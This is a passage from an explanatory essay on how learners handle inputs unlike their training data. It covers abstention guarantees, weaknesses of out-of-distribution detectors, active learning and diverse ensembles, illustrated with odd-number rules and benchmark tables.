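The theorem assumes that the training and test cases are random draws, that the teacher's rule belongs to a known set of rules, and that this rule stays the same. The size of the set enters through its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers wrongly on at most a share 2ε of future cases from Q and abstains on at most a share ε of future cases from P, where

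ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For rules that accept every number in a range, only the odd ones or only the even ones, d is 3. With 100,000 labelled cases, 100,000 unlabelled ones and δ = 0.05, the formula limits wrong answers to about 11 percent of test cases and abstentions to about 5.5 percent of cases like those in training.

The method starts with a rule that fits the training examples. It then looks for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the starting rule on many test cases, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the starting rule on more than a share ε of the test cases it would still answer. The teacher's rule is always one of the rules it could pick, so when the method stops, its answers are wrong on at most that share.

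Suppose the training numbers run from 1 to 30, the teacher accepts the odd ones, and the test numbers run from 1 to 60. The learner might start with "all odd numbers". The rule "odd numbers up to 30" fits the training data equally well but gives a different answer for the odd numbers from 31 to 59. The learner therefore abstains on those 15 numbers, a quarter of the test cases. It can still reject the even numbers above 30, because every candidate rule that fits the training data excludes them.

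However, the theorem sets no useful limit on abstentions when the test cases are very different from the training cases. The share of abstentions on Q can exceed the share on P by as much as the *total variation distance* between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. For example, if every test number is odd and above 30, the learner abstains on all of them.

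The guarantee also limits the share of mistakes, not the chance of a mistake on each answer. If only one test case in a thousand is an odd number above 30, the method can stop without abstaining on it. This is a problem for a system that searches, which may act on a single case.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, the combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions must be at least proportional to √(d/n). Halving that rate therefore takes about four times as many labelled examples, compared with about twice as many when training and test cases come from the same source.

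The unlabelled test cases are essential. In one experiment, networks learned eight lower-case letters and were then tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that does not use the test cases to decide when to abstain, rejected mostly capitals and made few errors. The researchers then took one letter of each kind that a classifier got wrong and made thousands of copies with invisible changes. SelectiveNet misclassified all of these copies. Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest method detected the unusual concentration and abstained on most of them.

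The method in *Beyond Perturbations* runs efficiently only if the best-fitting rule can be found quickly, which can be very hard even for simple rules. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared learners that reject individual cases with learners that can only accept or reject a whole test set. They proved that any efficient method for rejecting whole sets can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting individual cases, even though rejecting whole sets seems easier. Without assumptions about the training data, both tasks are probably hard even for rules that draw a straight boundary.

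Two papers make progress where such assumptions hold. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a much faster abstaining learner for rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" when every combination of features is equally likely in training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to sequences of actions, where the system can stop and hand over to an expert.

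### How well systems detect unfamiliar inputs

Developers mostly use *out-of-distribution detectors*, which score how unfamiliar each input seems. Many detectors measure a trained network's uncertainty about the label, or how far the network's internal features for the input are from those for the training examples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither a network's confidence nor its internal features show whether an input comes from a different source. A network that tells cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a cat if the aeroplane has the features it uses to recognise cats. Similarly, a network that has learned "odd" from the last binary digit alone would treat 9^999 the same as 19, so its confidence and internal features would not distinguish them.

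Li and colleagues set confidence-based detectors to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average across 14 networks, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Another network had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A detector using its internal features could hardly distinguish dogs from familiar images, because learning those three categories had not required the features that separate dogs from cats.

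Adding an "unfamiliar" category helps only with things that resemble the unfamiliar examples shown in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Larger models did better, but the internal features of the largest tested still could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

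Benchmarks from 2026 show how much detectors' performance varies. A common measure is the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports results for photographs, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) for reinforcement-learning agents, and *MOOD* (2026) for networks that predict the properties of materials.

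| Inputs | Detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs unlike the training categories | ReAct | 0.95 |
| Photographs close to the training categories | ReAct | 0.73 |
| Situations facing a trained agent | Best of those tested | 0.87 |
| Situations facing a trained agent | Disagreement among several networks | 0.72 |
| Materials | Best one that needs no unfamiliar examples | 0.53 |

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 image networks that had the same design but different training. No method was best for every network, and unfamiliar images that resembled the training categories were the hardest to detect. Detection improved with network accuracy up to a point, but training methods that raised accuracy further tended to make detection slightly worse.

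### Choosing which label to ask for

When a teacher is available, a learner can avoid a lot of guessing by asking a few well-chosen questions. Two questions are enough to tell which of Yudkowsky's four rules is right. The first is whether 9 fits, because two of the rules accept 9 and two reject it.

The same method works for the 82 rules. They differ only in whether they include 1 and in the largest odd number they accept, which can be any of the 41 odd numbers from 19 to 99. One question determines whether 1 is included. Asking about 59 then splits the 41 possible limits into groups of 21 and 20, and five more questions of this kind are enough to find the limit. That makes seven questions. Six would not be enough, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 rules. Finding the limit by asking about 21, 23, 25 and so on could take 40 questions.

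If every possible rule is a candidate, however, the learner has to ask about all 93 unlabelled numbers. If there is no largest number, it can keep roughly doubling the number it asks about until the teacher says no, but a teacher who means all odd numbers will never say no. Even a yes to 9^999 would leave the labels of larger numbers unknown.

Choosing questions in this way is a form of *active learning*. Taylor et al. illustrate it with an old story about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness. An active learner that considered both explanations would request the label for a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and that one label would rule out brightness.

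Asking for labels can also make abstention easier. Klivans and colleagues proved that if the learner can request labels for cases it chooses before it sees the test set, it can efficiently learn rules with a straight boundary, whatever the training and test distributions. Roughly, the learner uses these labels to estimate the boundary, labels the cases that are safely far from it, and then transforms the remaining cases so that more of them lie far from the boundary.

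Asking for more labels has two practical limits. A person may not know how to label a very strange case, and the learner can't ask about a distinction it hasn't considered. For example, a learner that has never represented brightness separately from the type of tank will not ask about an American tank in sunshine.

### Training models that disagree

Training several networks on the same data and rewarding them for using different features can find distinctions that a network would otherwise ignore. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues did this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) by comparing how each network's output would change if its input changed slightly. Two networks that respond to the same part of a picture have similar patterns of change, so the researchers penalized this similarity in addition to wrong answers.

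They tested the method on pictures made of four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In training, each part alone was enough to tell which of two classes the picture belonged to. In each test, only one part still matched the class, so a network that ignored that part would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best network in each group.

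| Informative part in the test | 32 ordinary networks | 32 diverse networks | 96 diverse networks | Network trained with only that part informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 51.2 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 50.1 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

The networks trained without the penalty all relied on the digit, even though they started from different random weights. Training many networks is therefore not enough to produce variety, because they all have the same simplicity bias. Adding the penalty made some networks use the other parts.

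The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In recognising activities such as climbing in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 networks improved from 64.9 to 67.1 percent accuracy. In recognising objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches, the best improved from 82.9 to 84.2 percent on average. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best network. In one check, though, a network they picked this way also did better than its ordinary counterpart on a separate set of pictures.

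The method doesn't guarantee that any of the networks will use the intended features. With too few networks, one may mix intended and misleading features, and with too many, the intended rule may be split among several. Picking the right network also requires information from outside the training data, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting. Picking the one with the highest accuracy on familiar data can fail. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases in which networks that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

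Other methods train networks to give different answers. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains a second network to fit the training data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from a different distribution. If the first network has learned "all odd numbers" and the unlabelled data include 23 and 9^999, the second would have to learn a rule that excludes them, such as "odd numbers within the range of the examples". A system can then abstain on inputs where the two networks disagree, or ask for their labels.

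This requires unlabelled examples of unfamiliar cases, though *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does without them. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates unfamiliar examples by blurring about 30 percent of the training images. It trains several output layers to label clear images correctly and to disagree about blurred ones. The layers may not disagree about other kinds of unfamiliar input, since they aren't trained to.

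### What each remedy needs in advance

| Remedy | What someone has to supply | Response to 9^999 after the seven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative concept | A language for rules, a way to measure how many cases each accepts, and the charge | No, for any charge above zero if the numbers have no limit |
| Abstention | A set of candidate rules that includes the teacher's | No answer |
| Asking for labels | The same set of candidates, and a teacher who can judge unusual cases | The teacher's answer |

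Asking for more labels is the best choice when a reliable teacher is available, because only it adds information about the concept. Without a teacher, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong "no" would do. Wrongly rejecting a safe burrito wastes some food, so a narrower concept may be good enough. A medical test that wrongly gives the all-clear can lead to a death, so declining to judge is safer if a doctor can take over.

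Training diverse models reduces the need to write candidate rules by hand, but someone still has to choose among the models. Hiding irrelevant context from the learner avoids that choice, but only if the designer already knows which features are irrelevant.

All three remedies can fail if the learner's description of a case leaves out the feature that matters. Suppose the five burritos contained iodised salt and the learner describes food only by its chemical elements and compounds. Radioactive iodine then has the same description as ordinary iodine. A conservative rule would accept the radioactive burrito. Every candidate rule would classify it as safe, so the learner would have no reason to decline to judge or to ask for a label.
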